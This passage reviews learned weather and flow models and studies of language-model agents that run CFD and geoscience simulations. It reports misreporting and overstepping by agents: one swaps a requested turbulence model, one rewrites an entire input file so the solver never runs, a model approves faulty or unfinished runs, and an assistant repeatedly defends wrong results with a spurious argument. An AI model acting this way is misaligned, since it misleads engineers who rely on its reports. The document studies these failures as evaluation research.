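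Selz and Craig started each model five times from weather conditions that differed by a thousandth of the normal measurement uncertainty. They then looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, including fast early growth of the differences, growth where rain was falling, and a finite limit on how far ahead anyone could forecast.

Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed none of the six, and their forecast range kept increasing as the initial error shrank. GraphCast, GenCast and some others showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise rather than storms. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from graphics chips, which normally run neural networks, to ordinary processors, both the noise and the fast growth disappeared. On graphics chips, both models would have passed a test that checked only the growth rate.

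Smoothness alone doesn't explain the failure, because the physics-based model showed all six signs, at least roughly, even on its coarsest grid. The main weakness of the evidence is that every run began on the same day in June 2021. Chen and colleagues, who also used that day, found that differences between forecasts grew realistically at large scales in all four of their models. At about 400 kilometres, only NeuralGCM started with differences small enough to test for fast growth, and it failed the test.

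In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained 12 networks on a simple set of equations with slow and fast variables, for which they knew the exact answer. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full data reproduced the butterfly effect, but its forecast errors were about seven times as large.

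They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but missed the rapid growth. The 1-hour version came much closer to the right growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This second example of the trade-off is less convincing, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error, and it also produced more small-scale variation than is physically possible.

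Another experiment supports their explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. One gave useful results up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward version did so up to 9.1 days into the future. A solver can't run backwards like this because reversing friction makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The network must therefore be doing something other than stepping the full equations through time.

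This failure doesn't make tomorrow's forecast worse, because today's measurement errors are large enough to hide the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig say the effect takes over only when those errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. The failure does matter to scientists who use learned models to find out how far ahead weather is predictable, since results from some of these models would suggest there is no limit.

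### Cars the model has not seen

In car design, a learned model may have to predict the flow around a shape nobody has simulated. *CarBench* (2025) compares models on 8,150 simulated cars from the DrivAerNet++ dataset. It scores their predictions of surface pressure but not of drag or lift, which are often what engineers want to know. *DrivAerStar* (2025) also scores drag.

The distinction matters because pressure errors of the same size can produce very different errors in force. In an invented example, air pressure pushes the front of a car backwards with 500 newtons and the rear forwards with 200, which leaves 300 newtons of drag. If a model makes both forces 5 per cent too large, the drag is 315 newtons, also 5 per cent too large. If the rear force is instead 5 per cent too small, the drag is 335 newtons, about 12 per cent too large.

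Huang and Stuart trained a model on 4,000 of the DrivAerNet++ cars. Its average error in surface pressure was 13.5 per cent with about 10,000 points on the surface and 12.0 per cent with 40,000. The error was far higher than average for some cars, and highest for a fairly tall one with strong changes in pressure over the bonnet.

The learned model's average error of 12 per cent is about as large as the error from stopping an ordinary solver too early in the same study. On a grid of 22 million cells, the solver's pressures after 2,000 iterations differed by 12.06 per cent from those after 7,000. Both runs used the same grid, so this difference measures only iterative error, and it shows that 2,000 iterations were far too few. An engineer can reduce that error by running the solver longer, but can't reduce the learned model's error this way. The model also predicts only surface pressure, so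 the engineer can't compute a full residual to help detect a bad case.

Learned models have even more trouble with cars from a different dataset. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) tests five models trained on the DrivAerML dataset on cars from another, DrivAerNet++, without retraining. Their lift errors were 4 to 25 times as large as on unseen DrivAerML cars. The error of the model that had done best on DrivAerML grew 13-fold. Further training on DrivAerNet++ brought that error down to about twice its original level, but the model's error on DrivAerML then rose ninefold.

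The difference in simulation methods may also be a cause, along with the unfamiliar shapes. According to *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025), DrivAerML contains 500 variants of one car, simulated with a hybrid of RANS and LES. The simulations in DrivAerNet++ use RANS. Even a model that had learned the hybrid method perfectly would disagree with the RANS results wherever the two methods disagree. To separate the causes, researchers would have to simulate some of the same cars with both methods.

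### Networks trained towards a proof

Some mathematicians instead train networks to satisfy flow equations almost exactly, to find out whether a frictionless fluid that starts out smooth can develop an infinitely steep change in velocity, called a singularity, within a finite time. No real fluid could do this, so a correct solution would be physically impossible, and the fault would lie in the equations.

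In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), a team from Google DeepMind and academic mathematics, looked for singularities that the slightest disturbance prevents from forming. Ordinary simulations struggle to find these because their small errors act as disturbances. The team rescaled space and time so that the developing singularity became a fixed shape, then trained a network to represent it. They trained the network without example flows, by directly reducing the residual of the equations, and designed it so that its output always had known features of the solution, such as its symmetry.

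McGreivy and Hakim point out that networks trained to minimize residuals are usually far slower than conventional solvers and often fail to converge. Wang and colleagues accept that such networks are not good general-purpose solvers and claim only to have found new solutions. Their largest residuals were around 10⁻¹³ for two solutions of a simplified one-dimensional equation, close to the rounding limit, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for equations that closely resemble those of a frictionless fluid next to a wall. Earlier networks had reached about 10⁻³ on those equations.

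Even a tiny residual doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. The number 1.414 nearly satisfies x² = 2, with a residual of about 0.0006. The number 0 nearly satisfies x² = −0.0001, with a smaller residual of 0.0001, but that equation has no real solution. Checking that 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more proves that the first equation has a real solution, because x² must then equal 2 somewhere in between.

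A proof for a flow is much longer, but it too must show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Mathematicians bound how errors behave near the approximate solution, and a computer checks the bounds with interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number to account for rounding errors. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes how mathematicians completed such a proof for a frictionless fluid with a wall, starting from an ordinary numerical solution.

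Wang and colleagues had one good check on their solutions, though it was not a proof. Based on theory, they expected the first unstable solution to have one independent disturbance that grows, the second to have two, and so on, and their solutions matched. They did not validate a fourth unstable solution for the fluid next to a wall because they could not compute it accurately enough. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) reports a better training method that reduced many of the residuals to rounding error.

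*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) presents a candidate singularity, not yet proven, for the harder problem of a frictionless fluid with no walls. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) sets out a way to complete the proof, which still requires certifying a large number of inequalities.

*Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (2026) goes from a neural network's solution for the shape of water waves to a checked proof. Interval arithmetic supplies the numerical bounds, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, verifies the reasoning built on them. A language model helped substantially with both parts, but readers don't have to trust it because Lean would reject a mistake in its reasoning.

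### Building conservation into the model

Engineers rarely need a proof, but they want a learned model to obey conservation laws every time. During training, developers can penalize predictions that break a law, which makes violations smaller but doesn't prevent them. They can also design the model so that it can't break the law, or put a solver inside it, as in NeuralGCM.

The alternative is to check each prediction afterwards. Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate the total mass of dry air in a forecast, which should stay constant, and measure its drift in per cent per day. A drift of 0.01 per cent a day (an invented figure) would change the average surface pressure by about 1 hectopascal over a ten-day forecast, which a weather forecaster could ignore. Over a year, the change would be about 36 hectopascals, which is too large for a climate scientist to ignore.

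The check needs the surface pressure, which some learned models don't predict. For those models, Kasteleyn and colleagues estimate it from the pressure at sea level or, if that isn't possible, take it from the reference data. When they use the reference data, a steady total is mostly evidence about that data.

NeuralGCM provides some evidence that building physics into a model helps, since it moved energy between scales correctly when three purely learned models did not. But it showed no real butterfly effect, and its ensemble version had too little energy at intermediate scales. Its built-in solver seems to have helped mainly with the large-scale motions it computes.

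Forcing a model's output to conserve mass exactly can also hide an error. Suppose a model divides the air into 100 cells that should each hold 1 unit of mass, and it predicts 3 units in one cell and 1 in each of the others. The total is 102, so a mass check would reveal the mistake. To make the total correct, a developer might multiply every cell's value by 100/102. The total is then exactly 100, but the bad cell still holds 2.94 units, and the other 99 cells, which were right before, now hold only 0.98.

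The corrected model will pass every mass check, whatever it predicts. A developer who adds such a correction should therefore report its size each time it is applied, because a 2 per cent correction is as much of a warning as a 2 per cent mass gap.

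## Language-model agents that run simulations, 2024 to 2026

A language-model agent takes over part of the engineer's work but still uses the solver, unlike a learned flow model, which replaces it. The agent reads a request in plain language, writes the input files, starts the program, reads its output and writes a report. The solver makes the same numerical errors as before, but the agent can also make an engineer's mistakes, including accepting a bad result.

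### From a request to a report

In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) follow one request through their agent of the same name, which runs the free CFD program OpenFOAM. The request was to simulate gas entering a channel at twice the speed of sound and meeting a step in the floor. It included the step's height and position, and a question about whether the result would pass the agent's checks.

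The language model copied the three numbers in the request and left every other setting blank. Ordinary code filled the blanks from a tested example and labelled each value as stated or assumed. It then checked that the case was within 14 limits, built a grid of 16,128 cells and ran OpenFOAM for 5,428 time steps. More code measured the results and applied 17 checks. The model read the measurements and recommended accepting the run, the code's verdict was the same, and the model wrote a summary. The job took 165 seconds, of which the solver used 102 and the four calls to the model about 22.

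The numbers in the summary were right, but they had units of seconds, pascals and kelvins, although the simulation used scaled units. The summary also included an irrelevant sentence about nozzles. Oza and colleagues therefore never treat the summary as evidence.

The step is easy because the agent starts from a working example and has only a few numbers to change. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) tested a language model on an OpenFOAM problem that simulates heat transfer between five regions and needs 56 consistent input files. Even with a complete working case to copy, the model wrote only about 43 of the files, and none of its five attempts ran. When ordinary code supplied the missing files from templates, all five ran.

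### Counting runs that finished

Early agents had high reported success rates, but the definition of success varied. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) cites pass rates of 80 to 85 per cent for MetaOpenFOAM and OpenFOAMGPT, two of the first agents for OpenFOAM, and 93 per cent for a similar agent on heat and mechanics problems. According to Oza and colleagues, the developers of OpenFOAMGPT 2.0 counted a run as successful if it finished without an error, and reported more than 450 simulations. The evaluations of Foam-Agent and ChatCFD also used error-free runs as the measure of success, but scored accuracy separately afterwards. The evaluation of MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 added a review by a language model and then by a person.

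Developers had good reasons to count finished runs. A script can check whether a program crashed, but for a new request nobody has the right answer to compare the result with. Early agents also failed mostly by writing files that the solver couldn't read, so a finished run was progress.

A trial by Taverniers and colleagues shows how misleading such a count can be. They asked an agent to simulate carbon dioxide stored underground, using a program called GEOS, and added help in stages. Each row below covers 20 attempts:

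| What the agent had | Valid input files | Acceptable simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The language model alone | 5 | 0 |
| Also the manual, examples and instructions | 20 | 0 |
| Also code that corrects the structure of the files | 20 | 0 |
| Also code that calculates the starting state and well settings | 20 | 20 |

A benchmark that counted only valid files would have shown a rise from 25 to 100 per cent, while the number of usable simulations stayed at zero. In the third row, for example, all ten attempts at one of the two problems started from the wrong pressure and temperature. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had used the same two problems while writing the code.

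### A model that inspects the plots

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans a study, runs it in OpenFOAM and drafts a paper. Because a run can finish and still be wrong, the agent uses a vision-language model, which can take in images as well as text, to decide which results to accept. After each run, the agent plots the flow quantities relevant to the request. The model first checks that the plots are readable, then judges in a second call whether they show the expected flow and match the request. If a case fails, the agent revises and reruns it.

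The inspection was useful in a study of flow over a step. The agent's own script had made a sign error in calculating the distance at which the flow rejoins the floor, which no solver log would show. The vision-language model noticed the problem, and the agent declined to rank the turbulence models. But the request had asked for four turbulence models, including a Reynolds-stress model, and the agent had replaced that one with a second version of the k–ε model, although one of its design principles forbids swapping the experiment.

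To test the inspection, Somasekharan and colleagues took four runs that had passed and damaged each in four ways:

| Planted failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| A requested output is missing | 4 of 4 |
| A number is far too large or small | 4 of 4 |
| The output contains zeros or other useless values | 4 of 4 |
| The run stopped too early | 2 of 4 |

The total of 14 out of 16 is good, but a few lines of ordinary code could find a missing file or a column of zeros. The model did worst on the unfinished runs, where the damage included changing the stated end time so that the run seemed complete.

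Getting better at reading pictures might not help to identify unfinished runs. Oza and colleagues describe a simulated flow around a cube in which the average drag had settled, changing by only 0.04 per cent between the last two stretches of the run. But the swings in the sideways force on the cube roughly doubled in size over the same period, so the flow was still developing. Pictures of the sideways velocity at four different times looked almost identical. Someone would have to think to plot the sideways force against time, which shows the growth clearly.

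Somasekharan and colleagues also included four undamaged runs as controls, but their results table covers only the damaged ones. A judge that rejected every run would have caught all 16 failures, so the score means little unless we also know how many of the undamaged runs the judge rejected.

Taverniers and colleagues tested a language model that reviewed input files before a run, measuring how often it caught faulty files and how often it approved valid ones. They prepared 12 pairs of files, each with one valid file and one that contradicted the request in a way their automatic checks would miss. The model found all 12 contradictions but approved only 1 of the 12 valid files, sending the other 11 to a person. At the same rates, in a hypothetical batch of 100 files with 10 faulty, it would flag all 10 and about 82 of the valid ones, leaving an engineer to read about 92 files. Taverniers and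 colleagues had decided beforehand that the model must approve at least 11 of the 12 valid files, and they left the model out of their main results.

The agent built by Somasekharan and colleagues also tests the grid, but not severely enough. It makes the cells about 10 per cent finer near walls and 5 per cent finer elsewhere, and sends a result for closer study only if it changes by more than 5 per cent. Even if every cell became 10 per cent narrower and the method were second-order, the remaining error would be

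change / (1.1² − 1) = change / 0.21

or nearly five times the change. A result that changed by just under 5 per cent could therefore still be wrong by 24 per cent and pass. So small a refinement also falls well short of the Journal of Fluids Engineering's factor of 1.3.

The agent's main discovery, a change to a turbulence model for flow over a row of hills, has a similar weakness. It was the best of 44 changes the agent tried, and it reduced the error in wall friction, measured against a direct numerical simulation, by 7.89 per cent. The agent used that simulation to score every attempt, so the result is calibration rather than validation. The formula adds corrections at fixed positions along the hill, and nobody has tested it on another shape.

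### Fixed criteria that the model cannot overrule

In CFD Forge, ordinary code, not the language model, decides whether to accept a run. The code compares the results with numerical limits that Oza and colleagues set for each type of flow. It can accept the run, reject it, mark it inconclusive or allow another attempt. The model can suggest what to do next, such as running the simulation for longer, but only from a fixed list of actions, and the code can block the suggestion.

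The limits have to suit the flow. At the end of the run in the step case, 16 per cent less gas was leaving the channel than entering it. A simple mass balance would have rejected this, but the result was right because gas was accumulating behind a shock moving upstream. Once the code included the stored gas, the balance closed almost to rounding error.

A rocket-like nozzle needed a different check. After 1 millisecond of simulated time, the computed exit conditions were within 0.7 per cent of theory, but the mass flow rate still varied by 1.35 per cent along the nozzle, above the limit of 0.1 per cent. The code rejected the run, which then passed at 6 milliseconds. A finished run of the same nozzle differed from theory by up to 1.83 per cent, so the flow had matched theory more closely before it settled than after.

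Oza and colleagues then tested whether the model could have judged the results itself. They made 18 altered copies of the recorded evidence from a good run, each with one fault, such as a negative density or a note that the solver had not finished. The model had to decide from the measurements whether to accept each copy, without knowing which checks had failed. Five of the faults were in data that it did not receive. It accepted 12 of the other 13 copies in all three repeats. One of those 12 had the solver marked as unfinished. The model usually reasoned that the run had reached its intended end time.

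They compared four ways of deciding. Two further tests used healthy runs for which the diagnostic code itself had given a false reading:

| Who decided | Faulty evidence accepted | Wrong decisions on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| A plain rule, with no language model | 0 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| The model, told the check results | 0 of 53 | 10 of 10 |
| The model proposed, but the code decided | 0 of 53 | 10 of 10 |
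| The model, not told the check results | 50 of 53 | 5 of 10 |

The difference between 50 and 0 is large, but it is limited as evidence. The faults were planted in the quantities the checks test, so the checks were almost certain to detect them, just as the grid tests of 2000 were almost certain to detect coding mistakes that changed the order of accuracy. The model was also small and fast, and the faults all came from one kind of flow. The model's instructions and permitted answers differed between the second and fourth rows, so the check results may not account for the whole difference.

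The first row matters most for designing an agent, because the plain rule reached the same verdicts as the full system without using a language model. The trial therefore gives no reason to use a language model to decide whether to accept results, though one may still be useful for reading requests and suggesting repairs. The trial also did not test whether the code would stop a model that ignored failed checks, because the model never proposed accepting a run that had failed a check when it had the check results.

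The last column shows what can go wrong when code has the final word. In one real session, OpenFOAM printed a routine start-up message that monitoring for arithmetic errors was on. The checking code wrongly classified this message as a fatal error. The language model, which was instructed to trust the checks, proposed stopping, and the agent abandoned a run that was working properly. In one of the planted tests, the model without the check results did better than the others because it hadn't received the false verdict, and it correctly proposed running the simulation longer.

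Passing the listed checks also doesn't establish that a result is accurate. One request was to check whether the computed flow over a step at three times the speed of sound depended on the grid. The agent ran 4,032 cells and then 16,128, both runs passed, and the model proposed accepting the result. The code blocked acceptance because nobody had set a limit on how much the answer could change between grids. That was the right decision. But no request sets such a limit for the step flow, and the agent doesn't compare its results with measurements, so an accepted run has only passed the listed checks on a single grid.

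### Checking that the agent did what was asked

An agent can pass every physical check while solving a different problem from the one requested. Taverniers and colleagues asked for carbon dioxide to be injected at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring until day 3,650. During development, the agent wrote input files that injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop on time. The mass balance was correct in each case because the amount of gas stored matched the amount the simulation had injected. Injecting 10 kilograms per second for the full 3,650 days would put in 12.5 times the requested amount.

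In another failure, GEOS had printed warnings about the schedule of events in an input file, and the agent rewrote the whole file to remove them. The rewrite also removed the event that made the solver run, so GEOS exited without taking a time step. Anyone counting runs that ended without an error might have recorded this one as a success.

Taverniers and colleagues responded by separating checks of the physics from checks that the simulation matches the request. Code now compares the injection rate and dates with the request before the run, and the stored mass with the requested amount afterwards. Five new runs of the injection problem passed all these checks. When the agent repairs a user's input file, it may change only one named part, and code confirms that the rest is still there. In a test with three planted defects, the language model fixed each one with a single edit and left two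 valid files alone. The team had chosen defects that its repair system could handle, so the test doesn't show how often the system would fix an unfamiliar one.

These checks are only as strict as their authors make them. One compares the requested permeability (how easily fluid passes through rock) with the values in the input file. It passes if any value is within a factor of 12 of the request, even one for a different layer of rock, so it can catch a mistake in the units but not much else.

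### An auditor with independent calculations

Chiang and He leave the decision to a person. In their study, a researcher trained in electrical engineering, who had taken no courses in fluid mechanics, used two AI assistants, OpenAI's GPT (through Codex) and Anthropic's Claude (through Claude Code), to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the simulated process, methane flows at low pressure through a hot tube and deposits carbon on copper foil.

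When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, none of the attempts converged. The researcher then built it in six stages, from temperature alone to the full chemistry. Each stage had a numerical test, fixed in advance, that did not depend on the assistant's opinion.

Both assistants first made an error that looked like a reaction consuming methane. Their formula was not in conservation form, because it balanced the speed times the methane fraction and left out the density. The gas warms from 300 to 1,273 kelvin in the furnace, so it expands and speeds up about 4.2-fold. If the flow alone carried the methane, the formula would therefore cut the methane fraction to 24 per cent of its starting value (1/4.2) without any reaction.

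In the simulations, diffusion changed the size and shape of the error. In one version, methane fell by less than 1 per cent, but the dip was at the copper foil, where a real reaction would consume methane. In another, which in effect left out transport by the flow, methane fell to 27 per cent of its inlet value across much of the furnace. A newcomer would have had no reason to doubt either result. An expert would have been more likely to spot the error, because methane diffuses so fast in this furnace that its fraction should be nearly uniform away from the foil. A newcomer can check for the error by switching off the reactions and seeing whether the methane fraction is the same throughout the tube. With the correct formula, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01 per cent.

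### An assistant that defended wrong results

The researcher had more trouble with Claude's model of how carbon covers the foil. The first version left out the factor that slows growth as the foil fills up. The second had mixed-up units and a reaction that had no effect on the gas. The third used an inverted density formula and predicted that carbon would cover 98.5 per cent of the foil in half a second.

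Claude defended all three versions by arguing that the behaviour was normal because the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed of transport, was small. When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude repeated the argument, first in more detail and then in different words. The simulation had converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced almost perfectly, so these checks did not contradict the argument.

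A short calculation shows that half a second is far too short to cover the foil. The time needed is roughly the number of places for carbon atoms divided by the rate at which the atoms arrive. Chiang and He put it at about 100 seconds, and the different rates in their paper give times from 90 to 900 seconds.

GPT also used the Damköhler argument to explain why its simulation showed no reaction, but the real cause was a faulty density formula. The same argument can be used to justify both a missing reaction and one 200 times too fast, so it is not evidence for either result. Chiang and He found this kind of mistaken defence in three of their four combinations of assistant and instructions. They conclude that asking an assistant to check its own equations is unreliable.

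When the researcher added requirements from published papers, such as the correct transport formula, GPT needed 9 prompts in total instead of 36, and Claude needed 10 instead of 16. But this did not remove the problem, since Claude's three defended versions all came from the runs with these requirements.

### The inlet speed by hand

GPT made a simpler mistake that lasted much longer. It set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second, and nobody noticed the error for another 13 prompts, although the correct value takes a few lines to work out.

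The gas flows at 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute. "Standard" means that the volume is measured at 0 °C and normal air pressure. At the tube's pressure of 106.6 pascals and an inlet temperature of 300 kelvin, each standard cubic centimetre expands to

(101,325 / 106.6) × (300 / 273.15) ≈ 1,044 cubic centimetres

The flow is therefore about 104,900 cubic centimetres per minute, or 1,749 per second. The tube is 2.54 centimetres wide, so its cross-section is π × 1.27², or 5.07 square centimetres, and the speed is

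1,749 / 5.07 ≈ 345 centimetres per second = 3.45 metres per second

Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin instead of 300 gives 14.6 metres per second, which is very likely where the wrong number came from. That speed is the right average for the hot part of the tube, which may be why it didn't look odd.

The researcher had a test for this stage, but it could not have caught the mistake. The test required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the speed at the inlet. If the inlet speed is four times too high, the centre speed is also four times too high, so the ratio stays the same.

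The test also doesn't fit the geometry. The factor of 2 is correct for smooth flow in a round tube, but Chiang and He write that all their simulations used a flat, two-dimensional slice, which behaves like the gap between two wide plates. In both cases the speed follows a parabola across the flow. In a flat gap, the average speed is two-thirds of the speed at the centre, so fluid at the centre moves at 1.5 times the average. In a round tube, more of the area is near the wall, where the fluid is slower, so the average is only half the speed at the centre and the factor is 2.

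A correct simulation of the flat slice would therefore give about 5.2 metres per second at the centre. The test's target is 6.9, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, so a correct result would be 25 per cent too low and would fail. The paper mentions early attempts with a round geometry, so the test may be left over from those.

The paper's Reynolds number of about 45 also looks wrong. The gas is mostly argon, with a density of about 0.0014 kilograms per cubic metre at the inlet and a viscosity of about 0.000023 pascal-seconds, which gives

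0.0014 × 3.45 × 0.0254 / 0.000023 ≈ 5

The flow is smooth at either value, so the difference doesn't affect the simulation. But it shows that people who audit an agent also make mistakes, so their calculations need checking too.

### Who should accept a result

The inlet speed error is useful for comparing the three kinds of judge. A vision-language model would probably miss the error, because plotting software scales its colours to the range of speeds, so a flow at 14.6 metres per second can look the same as one at 3.45. A fixed check of the mass balance would also miss it, because inflow equals outflow at either speed. A person with a calculator can find it in a few minutes, but only if they think to check the speed, which this researcher didn't do for 13 prompts.

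Once somebody has done the calculation, though, a program can repeat it on every run. For example, it could multiply the inlet speed by the area and density, then compare the result with the requested flow. Taverniers and colleagues do this where they can, writing a rule for each new kind of mistake they find. People's time is therefore best spent on new types of problem, with fixed rules handling those already worked through. This division also suits the time available. The graphene study took about 4 to 25 hours for each combination of assistant and instructions, including some waiting, while CFD Forge handled its step in under three minutes.

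A vision-language model can still be a useful extra check, since it may detect problems that no written rule covers. It should be able to flag a run for human review, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the run is good.

Some of these findings may not hold for newer models. Chiang and He used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in April and May 2026, and Taverniers and colleagues already used GPT-6 models to help write their software. A stronger model might write the whole graphene simulation in one attempt, or look for a mistake when questioned about its result. The 12 accepted faults in the CFD Forge trial are the least likely to recur with newer models, because Oza and colleagues used a small model and say a stronger one may do better. The study of the graphene assistants also followed only one researcher and one reactor.

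Other problems lie in the tests and don't depend on the model. The pictures of the cube show almost no sign of the growing force, the mass balance can't show that the injection rate is wrong, and a ratio of two speeds can't show that both are too high. A better model could still help by choosing a more suitable test.

### The same failures in rock mechanics

GEOS also calculates how rock deforms when fluid is pumped into it, so tests of GEOS offer some evidence from outside fluid flow. Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in a valid input file for such a problem and switched off the checks that normally run first. Four of the defects stopped the program at the start. With a fifth, which set the pore volume to 180 per cent of the rock's volume, the simulation ran to the end but failed the physical checks.

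The other two ran and passed. One gave the solid rock a negative density. The physical checks missed this because they covered only the fluid's density. The other gave the layer that should seal in the carbon dioxide the same permeability as the rock below it. Its results matched those of the valid file over the simulated period, but someone planning a storage site would need to know about a leaky seal. The permeability value is normal for rock, so only a comparison with the request could reveal the error.

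A separate test used a first time step a thousand times longer than the original and switched off one of the solver's safeguards. The run passed every physical check, but some of its results differed from the original by up to 8.57 per cent of their normal change, above the 1 per cent limit.

These tests suggest that plausible wrong results are a general problem in simulation, not just in fluids. They are weaker evidence about language models, because people planted the defects. Rock mechanics is also similar to CFD, since both have conservation laws and some exact solutions to test against. Taverniers and colleagues used one such solution, for a column of wet soil squeezed from one end, and found that GEOS's largest error in pressure fell from about 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent when they shortened the time steps. In a field without conservation laws or exact solutions, an agent's users would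 have far fewer ways to catch a convincing mistake.
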